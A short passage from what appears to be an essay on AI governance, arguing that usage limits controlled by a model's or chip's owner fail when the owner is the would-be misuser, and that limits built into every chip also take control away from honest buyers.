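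Letting the owner hold the key doesn't work when the owner is the potential attacker, because the owner can then remove the limit. Such an owner could be someone who downloads a model to get help with a weapon, or a government that buys AI chips for a forbidden project. A constraint on these owners has to take away some of their control, and if a manufacturer builds the same limit into every chip, honest buyers lose that control too.
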